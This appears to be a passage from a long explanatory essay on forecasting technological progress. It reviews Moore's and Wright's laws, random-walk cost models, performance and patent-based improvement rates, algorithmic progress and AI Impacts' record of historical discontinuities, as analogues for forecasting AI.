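Here t is the year, B is a constant that sets the starting level, and m is the rate of decline. With m = 0.10, cost falls by 9.5 percent a year. The formula does not depend on how much anyone produces or spends.

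Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying aircraft manufacture. In his version cost depends on cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

cost = B·x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, and w sets how strongly cost responds to it. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−w), a factor engineers call the progress ratio. With a progress ratio of 0.8, each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent.

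Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Moore's and Wright's formulas are equivalent whenever production grows exponentially. If cumulative production follows x = A·e^(g·t), solving for t and substituting into Moore's formula gives Wright's formula, with w = m/g. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond put m at 0.10, and Nagy and colleagues put the doubling time of production at roughly three years, which makes g about 0.23. Then w is 0.43 and the progress ratio is 0.74, so a cost decline of about 10 percent a year is equivalent to a decline of 26 percent per doubling of cumulative production.

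Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of their 62 technologies. Their direct estimates of w, the exponent in Wright's law, closely matched m/g, the rate at which costs fell divided by the rate at which cumulative production grew.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. If the growth rate of solar production doubled, so that cumulative output doubled every 18 months, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by 18 percent a year, instead of the roughly 10 percent that Moore's law would still predict. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not contain enough cases of this kind to show which law is right. This makes it less useful for forecasting AI during an investment boom, when the growth of production can change suddenly.

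### The forecasting test of 2013

Nagy and colleagues compared six rules. The first three were Moore's, Wright's, and a version of Wright's with a one-year lag. In the fourth, by Goddard, cost depends on annual production, so that only economies of scale matter. The fifth, by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, combines Wright's rule with Goddard's, and the sixth, by the economist William Nordhaus, combines Wright's with Moore's.

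The researchers tested the rules by hindcasting. For each technology, they started from a past year, fitted each rule to the data up to that point, and predicted the cost in every later year on record. They then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 37,745 prediction errors across all the technologies and rules.

"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" measures each error as the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and actual cost, then takes its square root, because the square root grew linearly with the forecasting horizon. The square root started at 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the forecasting rule, and rose by about 0.025 a year. The abstract gives this rate as 2.5 percent a year, which is easy to misread as the growth of the error itself. If the logarithms are to base ten, as the charts indicate, the typical forecast is wrong by a factor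 of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Goddard's rule did worse over short horizons, and the rule combining Wright's and Goddard's did worse over long ones. Nordhaus's rule fitted the past well but predicted so erratically that the researchers judged it over-fitted and removed it from the comparison.

The ranking deserves less attention than it usually gets. Technologies differed from one another about ten times as much as the rules did, so a forecaster gains more from knowing which technologies are predictable than from choosing a formula. The test also gave Wright's law the actual production in the target year, which a real forecaster would not know. The order also depended on the sample. *Patterns of technological evolution* (Farmer, 2009), an early version of the work in lecture slides showing 17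 technologies, reported that the Wright–Goddard mixture consistently beat Moore's law. That advantage disappeared with 62 technologies.

### Costs as a random walk

Nagy and colleagues drew a trend line through the record and took their forecasts from that line. This can give odd results when the latest price is far from the trend. For example, solar costs had risen for several years before 2009, so the forecast for the following year was a sharp drop back to the line.

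Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price. In their model, the logarithm of cost is a random walk with drift:

ln p(t) = ln p(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here p is the cost, and the drift μ is the average yearly change in its logarithm, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The random shock n(t) has standard deviation K, called the volatility. A bad year has a permanent effect in a random walk because the next year's change starts from the current year's cost, whereas a trend-line model treats it as a temporary departure from the line.

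Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel, so the estimate depends only on the first and last prices in the window. AI forecasts can likewise differ because they start in different years.

Two things make the forecast wrong. The shocks accumulate, and the estimated drift differs from the true one by an amount that counts again every year. For a forecast τ years ahead, they combine to give

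variance of the error = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

A ten-year forecast based on only five yearly changes has 10 units of variance from future shocks and 20 from uncertainty about the drift. With 33 yearly changes, uncertainty about the drift adds 3.

No single series is long enough to test this, so Farmer and Lafond pooled data from 53 technologies. Using windows of five changes, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each forecast error by the technology's volatility and by the square root of the bracket above. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should all follow one known distribution, whether they come from a one-year forecast for beer or a fifteen-year forecast for memory chips.

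The simple model failed. Its predicted squared errors were too small by about a factor of two. Yearly cost changes turn out to be correlated, so a year of unusually fast decline tends to come before another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of last year's shock carry over into this year's change:

ln p(t) − ln p(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

Here v is the new shock in each year and θ is the fraction that carries over. Setting θ to 0.63 reproduced the errors across all twenty horizons. This value was chosen because it fitted, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a fresh test would be, though a single value might not have fitted every horizon. The estimates for individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, which was inconsistent with the pooled errors.

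They also found that errors shrank as the window grew from 4 years to 16, as expected if each technology improves at a fairly constant rate. But beyond a horizon of 11 years, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

### A ten-year forecast for solar modules

In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. From 33 yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, Farmer and Lafond estimate an average change of μ = −0.10 and a standard deviation of K = 0.15. They use θ = 0.63 for the autocorrelation parameter. Over ten years the average change adds up to −1.0, so the median forecast for 2023 is 0.82 × e^(−1), or $0.30 in 2013 dollars.

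With correlated shocks, the variance is K²·A/(1 + θ²), where

A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)·(τ + τ²/m)

The last bracket is 10 + 100/33 = 13.0, and the one before it is 2.62. Multiplying them and subtracting 1.26 gives A = 32.9. Dividing by 1.40 and multiplying by 0.0225 gives a variance of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.73. Two standard deviations either way, which covers about 95 percent of outcomes, is a factor of 4.3, so the price in 2023 should lie between $0.07 and $1.29. There is roughly an 8 percent chance that it is higher than in 2013.

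| Assumption | Median for 2023 | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 33 yearly changes, θ = 0.63 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 33 yearly changes, θ = 0 | $0.30 | $0.10 to $0.89 |
| 5 yearly changes, θ = 0.63 | $0.30 | $0.04 to $2.56 |

The last row keeps the same drift and volatility and changes only the length of the record. Even that range is too narrow, because volatility estimated from five changes is unreliable.

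The other 52 technologies did not affect the median here. They supplied θ and the evidence that the error formula works. This is a problem for the composite approach. If costs follow a random walk with a drift specific to each technology, donors that match the target's early rate will, on average, continue at about that rate, which the target's own record already provides. Averaging also hides risk. A composite of five equally weighted donors with equal volatility and independent shocks is less than half as volatile as any one of them. Its smooth path is therefore no evidence that the target's path will be smooth. Donors can add more when the target has only a few years of data, because they show how often a fast start lasted.

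### The spread of improvement rates

Some technologies in the data hardly became cheaper. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, whereas solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond's estimated annual cost changes for their 66 series range from a 57 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. The table converts their logarithmic rates into percentages and leaves volatility in logarithmic form.

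| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in cost | Volatility (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 0.24 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | −36% | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −30% | 0.29 |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | −11% | 0.10 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 0.15 |
| Milk, United States | 79 | −2% | 0.02 |
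| Carbon black | 9 | −1% | 0.02 |
| Crude oil | 23 | +1% | 0.07 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | 0.22 |

The distribution of annual rates of cost decline has a large gap. Of the 53 technologies with a statistically significant decline, 48 became cheaper by between 1 and about 11 percent a year, and the median was about 7 percent. The costs of the other five fell by 30 percent a year or more. Four of these are electronic hardware and the fifth is DNA sequencing. Polyester fibre had the fastest decline in the slower group, and laser diodes had the slowest in the faster group.

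The donor pool for a technology that improves as fast as computing hardware therefore contains only five series, two of which have 13 years of data. A composite cannot improve faster than its fastest donor, so no composite of these series can match a target whose cost falls faster than that of DNA sequencing did in its best years.

Fast improvement also comes with more uncertainty. Across the 53 technologies, volatility was close to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the logarithmic improvement rate, a line that accounts for 87 percent of the variation. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance, but they suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid progress magnifies fluctuations.

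The effect on forecasts is large. For a technology with a drift of −0.50, about the rate of transistors, the line implies a volatility of 0.40. With 33 yearly changes on record, the median forecast is that its cost will be 148 times lower after ten years, but the 95 percent range runs from 3 to about 7,000 times lower. Transistor costs were less volatile than the line implies.

### How the selection affects the results

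Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, so they tested each of the 66 series for a significant decline in cost and dropped the 13 that failed. These included nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar, Brazilian ethanol, gas-fired power and onshore gas pipelines. The test removed six of the ten energy series.

The test used each technology's complete record, which a forecaster partway through that record would not have had. In the 1960s it would have been hard to know that nuclear power belonged with the excluded technologies. For several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. The published error ranges therefore apply to technologies that are already known to keep improving. A donor pool for AI should include the 13 excluded technologies, and Our World in Data's copy makes that easy.

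Farmer and Lafond reply that their results don't depend much on which technologies they include. They picked half of the technologies at random, 10,000 times, and the errors still grew in the same pattern. But every random half came from the 53 technologies that had passed the test, so this could not show how leaving out the failures affected the results.

Nagy and colleagues make a similar defence, that using many independent series should turn any biases into random noise. This would be true if the biases were unrelated. But if people mostly compile statistics on commercially successful products, every additional series is biased in the same direction. Requiring ten unbroken years of production data has the same effect, because it excludes any product that disappeared after six years. Their database also has few technologies whose annual production fell significantly.

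Long series have a lot of weight in the test, because the number of possible forecasts rises with the square of a record's length. American milk accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, about a fifth. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving each technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively. The shortage of long records is harder to correct. Only 26 of the 53 series are long enough to test a ten-year forecast, and only nine a twenty-year one.

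### Learning or demand?

Wright's law would matter a great deal to a government deciding what to subsidise, because it implies that buying more of a technology will make it cheaper. People usually explain it as learning by doing, in which workers and engineers find improvements as they gain experience. But production and cost would show the same correlation if costs fell for another reason, such as advances in basic science, and the lower prices then attracted more buyers. Sahal's algebra produces a value for w in either case, so w can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

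Nordhaus set out this objection in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, and Nagy and colleagues accept much of it. They think the poor forecasts from Nordhaus's own two-part rule show how hard it is to separate learning from other sources of change. But they see some evidence of learning in the fact that Goddard's rule forecasts poorly over short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production contains information that annual production lacks. This distinguishes learning from economies of scale, but it doesn't rule out that low prices cause high production.

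A better test of Wright's law needs production that rose for reasons unrelated to price. Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer used the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons and equipment because they needed them. In a 2022 article in the *Journal of Economic History*, they attributed the fall in costs about equally to accumulated experience and to a trend that continued regardless of it. If that result carries over to AI, a surge in spending would speed up the decline in costs, but by only about half as much as Wright's law on its own implies. It may well not carry over, since wartime factories made physical goods to a fixed design.

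Wright's law can be unstable even as a description. Farmer's 2009 slides show two published fits for solar modules, with progress ratios of 0.74 and 0.83. They also include an estimate of the investment needed for a new energy source to compete with coal, which rises from $30 billion to $300 billion as the ratio increases from 0.75 to 0.85.

### Later work

*How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) extended the random-walk approach to Wright's law and tested it on 51 products and technologies. Wright's law again did only slightly better than Moore's. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. A forecaster therefore learns very little from finding that the two agree.

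The Oxford group concludes that many technologies improve at rates persistent enough to use in forecasts. Lafond reviews this work in "Forecasting Technological Progress", a working paper that Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking released in March 2025 and he revised that December. The finished version is in a two-volume collection that the Santa Fe Institute's press published on 12 February 2026. The individual chapters are available free through the institute's *SFI Press launches The Economy as an Evolving Complex System IV*.

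Rates of improvement may not stay constant over very long periods. Studies of computing across many decades found that improvement accelerated, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate is a reasonable approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. Most series in the database are far too short to contain such an acceleration, so a composite built from them would probably not project one.

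Farmer ended his 2009 slides by asking how to deal with new technologies. Under the formulas he later published with Lafond, a cost series needs at least four yearly changes before the method can give a usable average error for its forecast. With only three, the expected squared error of the rescaled forecasts is infinite.

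## What do the records of technical performance add?

A record of cost per unit doesn't show improvements in what the unit can do. For example, lead-acid batteries date from 1859, and Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, found that up to 2005 no other type stored more energy per dollar. By cost alone, the lithium batteries of the 1980s were no advance. But in 2005 lithium batteries stored the most energy by weight, 190 watt-hours per kilogram, and weight matters more in a phone than cost per watt-hour.

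Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used functional performance measures, which divide the output users want by something they must give up to get it. For energy storage, they used watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar. Cost per unit is a special case, because inverting dollars per watt gives watts per dollar.

Koh and Magee grouped technologies by function, such as storing energy or transporting information, so that a record continues when one device replaces another. Most of their series begin in the late nineteenth century and end around 2005. They fitted an exponential curve, as in Moore's law, to the highest value in each period. Information technologies improved by 19 to 37 percent a year and energy technologies by 3 to 13 percent. They suggest that information technology is easier to split into parts that engineers can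 improve separately. Converting energy also always wastes some of it, whereas information can travel without loss.

Of the 14 measures in Koh and Magee's two studies, only one, engine power per dollar, clearly levelled off. It had hardly improved in 60 years, perhaps because manufacturers were spending money on fuel efficiency, noise and emissions, which the measure leaves out. Koh and Magee conclude that S-curves describe the spread of products but not technical capability. If they are right, AI forecasters cannot take a saturation level from performance records.

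Other records contain long pauses. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers 11 series with 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, many lasting decades. The researchers identified both by eye, without statistical tests. The two findings are compatible because Koh and Magee also saw individual approaches level off, such as power transmission by alternating current, while newer ones continued the trend. Someone forecasting one approach to AI, such as large language models, should therefore allow for a plateau that would not appear in a record of the whole function.

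### Technological domains and their measured rates

Magee's group later used a narrower unit, the technological domain. A domain is a set of inventions that perform the same function using the same body of scientific knowledge. Batteries, capacitors and flywheels all store energy, but they are separate domains because they rely on different science.

*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) provides the performance records free on the repository Mendeley Data. Members of the group searched scientific articles, magazines and industry reports for long, credible series on as many technologies as possible. The records contain 398 observations, an average of 13 per domain.

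The improvement rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of performance over time. The dataset gives this slope as an exponent, and the table converts it into a yearly percentage for nine domains. Optical telecommunications, for example, has an exponent of 0.651, which equals an improvement of 92 percent a year.

| Domain | Measure | Years of data | Observations | Improvement per year |
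|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | Bandwidth × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 13 | 92% |
| Wireless telecommunications | Data rate | 1970–2009 | 15 | 66% |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 12 | 44% |
| Electronic computation | Calculations per second | 1943–2007 | 19 | 39% |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 7 | 34% |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 35 | 10% |
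| Batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 13 | 7% |
| Combustion engines | Watts per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 24 | 6% |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 1996–2015 | 20 | 1% |

The median improvement rate across the 30 MIT domains is about 16 percent a year. Eight domains improved by more than 43 percent a year, equivalent to a 30 percent yearly fall in cost. Only five of Farmer and Lafond's 66 cost series fell that fast. The MIT records therefore give AI forecasters more fast-improving analogues, including medical scanners and 3D printing.

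Some of that speed comes from how the researchers built the measures. The measure for 3D printing multiplies printing speed by build volume, then divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. If all five improved by 8 percent a year, the combined measure would rise by 47 percent, close to the 46 percent in the dataset. Measures can also differ between technologies that do the same job. Light-emitting diodes improved by 44 percent a year and incandescent bulbs by 5 percent, but the dataset measures light per lamp for the diodes and light per dollar for the bulbs.

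To estimate the rates, the researchers used only observations that set a new record and, where the series was long enough, only those after 1976. The fitted rates therefore leave out setbacks, and some cover a shorter period than the full data. The choice of period can matter a great deal. The 34 percent improvement in genome sequencing equals a 25 percent yearly fall in cost, whereas the cost in Farmer and Lafond's series, which runs to 2013, fell by 57 percent a year. For solar panels, the two sources agree on a yearly fall of about 10 percent.

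The exponential curve fits these records well. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014), an earlier study of 28 of the domains by Magee, Basnet and colleagues, found a high-quality fit between performance and time in every domain. When the number of patents, a measure of inventive effort, replaced time, fewer than half of the domains passed the same tests. Magee, Basnet and colleagues recommend Moore's law for records that combine many designs, and experience curves such as Wright's law for a single design in one factory. AI records that follow successive models from several companies combine many designs.

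### Two measures of one domain

The estimated rate of progress in electrical power transmission depends heavily on the measure used. Koh and Magee found that from 1889 to 2005, power multiplied by the distance it travels rose by 13.2 percent a year, while the same quantity per dollar of construction cost rose by only 4.3 percent. Over a decade, the first measure multiplies by about 3.5 and the second by about 1.5.

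Power transmission improved more slowly per dollar than on the measure without cost, because engineers carried more power further by building higher-voltage lines, which cost more. Both rates are uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way. Koh and Magee consider their cost estimates unreliable, but they think the slower growth per dollar is real. The 30-domain dataset includes only the measure without cost, so a forecaster who relied on it would conclude that power transmission improved at an average rate, although its improvement per dollar was among the slower ones.

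AI developers can improve a model's results by spending more on training, so a record of the best result each year will rise faster than a record of results per dollar. A forecaster should match records of best results with donor technologies whose measures ignore cost, and records of results per dollar with donors that are also measured per dollar.

### Rates predicted from patents

The 30 measured domains account for less than 15 percent of US patents, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* (2021). In software and clinical medicine, researchers have rarely, if ever, recorded performance over long periods. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (preprint 2020, final version 2021), Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee tried to fill the gap by predicting improvement rates from patents.

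They first sorted US patents into domains. Each patent has both a US and an international classification, and Magee's group had found that the patents in both a particular US class and a particular international class represent a technology well. This method produced 1,757 domains covering 97 percent of US patents.

Next, they calculated how central each domain is in the network of patent citations. A patent is central if many chains of citations from later patents to earlier ones pass through it. The predictor is the average centrality of the patents that a domain's own patents cite. To make centrality comparable across years, they compared each patent's value with those in 1,000 randomised networks and then ranked it among patents from the same year, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

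Finally, they used the 30 measured domains to estimate how the improvement rate depends on centrality. In Triulzi and Magee's figures, each increase of 0.1 in centrality multiplies the predicted rate by about 1.85. Hybrid corn has a centrality of 0.29 and electronic computation has 0.78, so the predicted exponent for computation is about 21 times that for corn.

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, report that centrality accounts for 64 percent of the variation in measured rates, a correlation of about 0.8. They chose centrality by repeatedly fitting their equation to a random half of the domains and testing it on the other half. An earlier predictor, in Benson and Magee (2015), *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, had a correlation of 0.76 with measured rates. The number of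 patents is a much worse predictor, with a correlation of 0.38 in Benson and Magee's 2016 *Correction*. A surge in AI patents is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving quickly.

Predicted rates of improvement range from 2 percent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216 percent, for systems that exchange information across several channels. More than 80 percent of domains are predicted to improve by less than 25 percent a year. Most of the domains predicted to improve faster than computer chips are in software and algorithms, so AI would probably be one of these faster domains.

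But a predicted rate is much weaker evidence than a measured one. It has no unit, so it is unclear what improves by 216 percent a year, and power transmission shows that the choice of unit could change the rate threefold. It is also a single number without yearly observations, so a domain that has only a predicted rate can't be a donor.

The predictions are least reliable in the cases that matter most for forecasting AI. The fastest measured domain has an exponent of 0.65, so any higher prediction extrapolates beyond the data. The equation predicts that electronic computation, one of the measured domains closest to AI, improves by 177 percent a year, but the measured rate is 39 percent. For genome sequencing, it predicts 13 percent a year, but the measured rate is 34 percent. Predicted and measured exponents differ by more than a factor of two in nine of the 30 domains, even though the equation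 comes from these same domains.

Patent data can also be misleading because patenting changes over time. In *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026) predicted how later inventors would reuse new combinations of patent classes. Seven features known in the first year gave a score of 0.914, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the calendar year alone gave 0.874. Singh, Triulzi and Magee reduce this risk by ranking patents within each year, but their equation still assumes that citations mean the same thing in software as in engines or corn.

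### Nordhaus's record of computing

The economist William Nordhaus compiled a direct record of computing performance, so researchers don't need to rely on patents for this technology. He uses a standard operation, a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications, to compare a person calculating by hand with a mechanical calculator or an electronic computer. He measures speed in millions of standard operations per second and divides the inflation-adjusted cost by that speed. Much of the data comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*.

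In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus estimates that performance has improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the standard he uses. Prices based on performance also fell much faster than those in official statistics. Growth was uneven. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War, or about 2 percent a year, and an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* gives his estimates as less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent after 1980.

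Koh and Magee fitted a single exponential to calculations per second from 1890 to 2004 and found growth of 36.8 percent a year. The curve accounts for 94 percent of the variation, but a good exponential fit does not rule out a major change of pace. A forecaster in 1935 who extrapolated computing's record to that date would have missed nearly all of the progress that followed.

The growth rate also depends on the type of operation counted. AI Impacts estimates that since the 1940s, the number of instructions per second that a dollar buys has grown tenfold about every 5 years (58 percent a year), while the number of floating-point operations per second, which handle numbers with decimal points, has grown tenfold about every 7.7 years (35 percent a year). At these rates, a dollar buys 10,000 times as many instructions per second after 20 years, but only about 400 times as many floating-point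 operations. Training AI models consists mainly of floating-point operations, so the slower series better matches the cost of training.

### Progress in algorithms

Progress in computing comes from both faster hardware and better algorithms, which solve the same problem in fewer steps. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers 113 algorithm families, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, with discoveries from the 1940s to the 2010s. A family is a group of algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. The dataset includes only families that a textbook author thought important enough to discuss.

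Sherry and Thompson count an algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem. They measure the gain as the number of problems the new algorithm can solve in the time the family's first algorithm needed for one. This gain depends on the size of the problem. If the number of steps falls from n² to n × log₂(n), where n is the number of items, the new algorithm is about 100 times faster with a thousand items and about 33 million times faster with a billion. If that were the family's only improvement in 50 years, its average rate of improvement would be 10 percent a year for the small problem and 41 percent for the large one.

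Among the 110 algorithm families with published rates, the median improved by 6 percent a year for problems with a thousand items, 15 percent for a million and 28 percent for a billion. At a million items, 30 percent of families improved faster than computer hardware did. Just under half of the families hardly improved, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. Sherry and Thompson left out constant multipliers, which can be large enough to make an algorithm useless in practice. When they included the multipliers for the 65 percent of families with enough information, the results were almost the same.

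These records do not fit AI well. Sherry and Thompson include only exact algorithms, which guarantee the correct answer to a mathematically defined problem, whereas machine learning produces approximate answers to tasks that often have no such definition. The algorithm families they study also improve in rare, large steps, so an average yearly rate describes hardly any actual year.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, covers fewer areas but includes chess and Go programs and some forms of machine learning. MIRI, the research institute that published it, defines algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware. Grace found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, and that they came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. The results probably differ because Grace measured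 working programs, which programmers can improve a little at a time, while Sherry and Thompson measured worst-case limits, which change only when somebody discovers a better method. Grace's series are the closer analogue for forecasting AI software, though six areas are too few to show how often such progress stalls.

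## What does the compilation of sudden jumps in progress record?

Most of the records described so far are smooth enough to sum up in one yearly rate. AI Impacts collected exceptions, cases in which years or centuries of progress happened at once. Katja Grace, who also wrote the 2013 study of algorithms, led the search from 2015 to 2020, working mainly with Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo.

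AI Impacts wanted evidence on whether AI will improve abruptly on its way to human-level ability, as some researchers expect, or follow its existing trends, as others do. According to its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), an abrupt change would be more likely to come early, take people by surprise and shift power. In that case, researchers should work on warning signs and preparation and spend less time extrapolating current trends. The group planned to find out how often other technologies had improved abruptly, use that frequency as a baseline for AI, and adjust it with evidence specific to AI.

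### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts (2019) first collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped, by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for good cases and searching Google's images for graphs showing abrupt changes. The researchers never finished examining about fifty of the suggestions.

One invention can be judged on many measures. A new cotton gin, which takes the seeds out of cotton, might raise the weight of cotton that one person can clean in a day, or lower the cost of cleaning it. For each case, the researchers favoured measures for which they could find historical data, and generally recorded the best performance they were confident of at each date.

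They then decided, for each new point, what the trend had been up to that date. A researcher judged whether it looked linear or exponential and how far back it went. The past rate is the average progress between the first and last points of that stretch. The size of a discontinuity follows from it:

discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) / past rate − years since the last value

In AI Impacts' example, a series stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same formula uses the logarithms of the values. If a researcher judged that this series had been growing by a third of a percent a year, the gain would equal 86 years of progress and the discontinuity would be 81 years.

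Because the formula subtracts the years that have passed, a jump that only returns a technology to its past trend does not count as a discontinuity. For example, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress in one step has a discontinuity of zero.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. A researcher then judged whether each one was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. The George Washington Bridge in New York was judged robust. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) reports that the longest suspension span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge added more than 500 metres, which is over 130 years of progress at that rate.

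### The totals and the ten largest clear cases

The finished compilation has 21 case studies and 38 trends.

| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Robust, over 10 years | Robust, over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Share of the 38 trends with at least one | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

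Other published totals mostly count different things. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can move several trends. Ten events caused a robust discontinuity of over a century, five caused robust discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years, and the other 48 departed from trends too unclear for the departure to be remarkable. The last two groups make up the "53 events" that AI Impacts often quotes, a figure unrelated to the 53 percent of trends in the table. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 in the summary. Some older quotations of the project give a total of 68 discontinuities in 17 trends, which dates from before AI Impacts had finished adding cases.

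| Event | Year | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
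| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

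These ten events account for all 14 robust discontinuities of over a century because three of them count in more than one trend. The pyramid counts in three trends for the height of structures, the ship in two for size, and the flight in two for speed.

Several of the ten jumps depend on a threshold. Aeroplanes had improved gradually since 1903, but their speed could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, if it had that range, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By 1919, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Missiles are a stronger case, because a ballistic missile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted this discontinuity. An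 AI forecaster could likewise track abilities that are improving but still fall short of what some practical task requires.

### Nuclear weapons

Explosives experts compare materials by the mass of TNT that would produce the same explosion. Over about a thousand years, the best figure rose from around 0.5 kilograms of TNT per kilogram of explosive to around 2, an increase of 0.14 percent a year. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, a step that would have taken about 5,600 years at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses dated records and puts the discontinuity at about 7,000 years of progress at past rates. The estimate is still over 3,000 years with a linear trend, or without the early figure for gunpowder.

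The discontinuity disappears when measured by cost. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920. The marginal cost of an early plutonium bomb was about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average cost was $111,000 with the Manhattan Project included. These figures are rough because the bomb's price comes from an anecdote and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also finds that wartime manufacturing costs were comparable, but estimates that by 1950, with more than a hundred bombs in stock, nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper than firebombing, even with a share of the development cost included. On that estimate, the cost advantage arrived over about five years.

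Writers on AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have used nuclear weapons as an analogy for rapid progress in AI. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, objects that the analogy is about a single pile of nuclear material going from almost inert to extremely reactive as it grows, which is a different event from the jump in the historical record. A record of the best explosive in each year would not include that change, because it happens inside one device. AI Impacts attributes the jump in the record to the difference in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions.

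The progress after the first bomb may matter more for a forecast. By 1960 the best weapon was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, a ratio that had grown by about 60 percent a year since 1945.

### The *Great Eastern*

The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship launched in 1858, was about six times larger than any other ship at the time. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. This seems reasonable, because three years before the launch, the largest ship in the world was only about 4 percent bigger than the largest warship.

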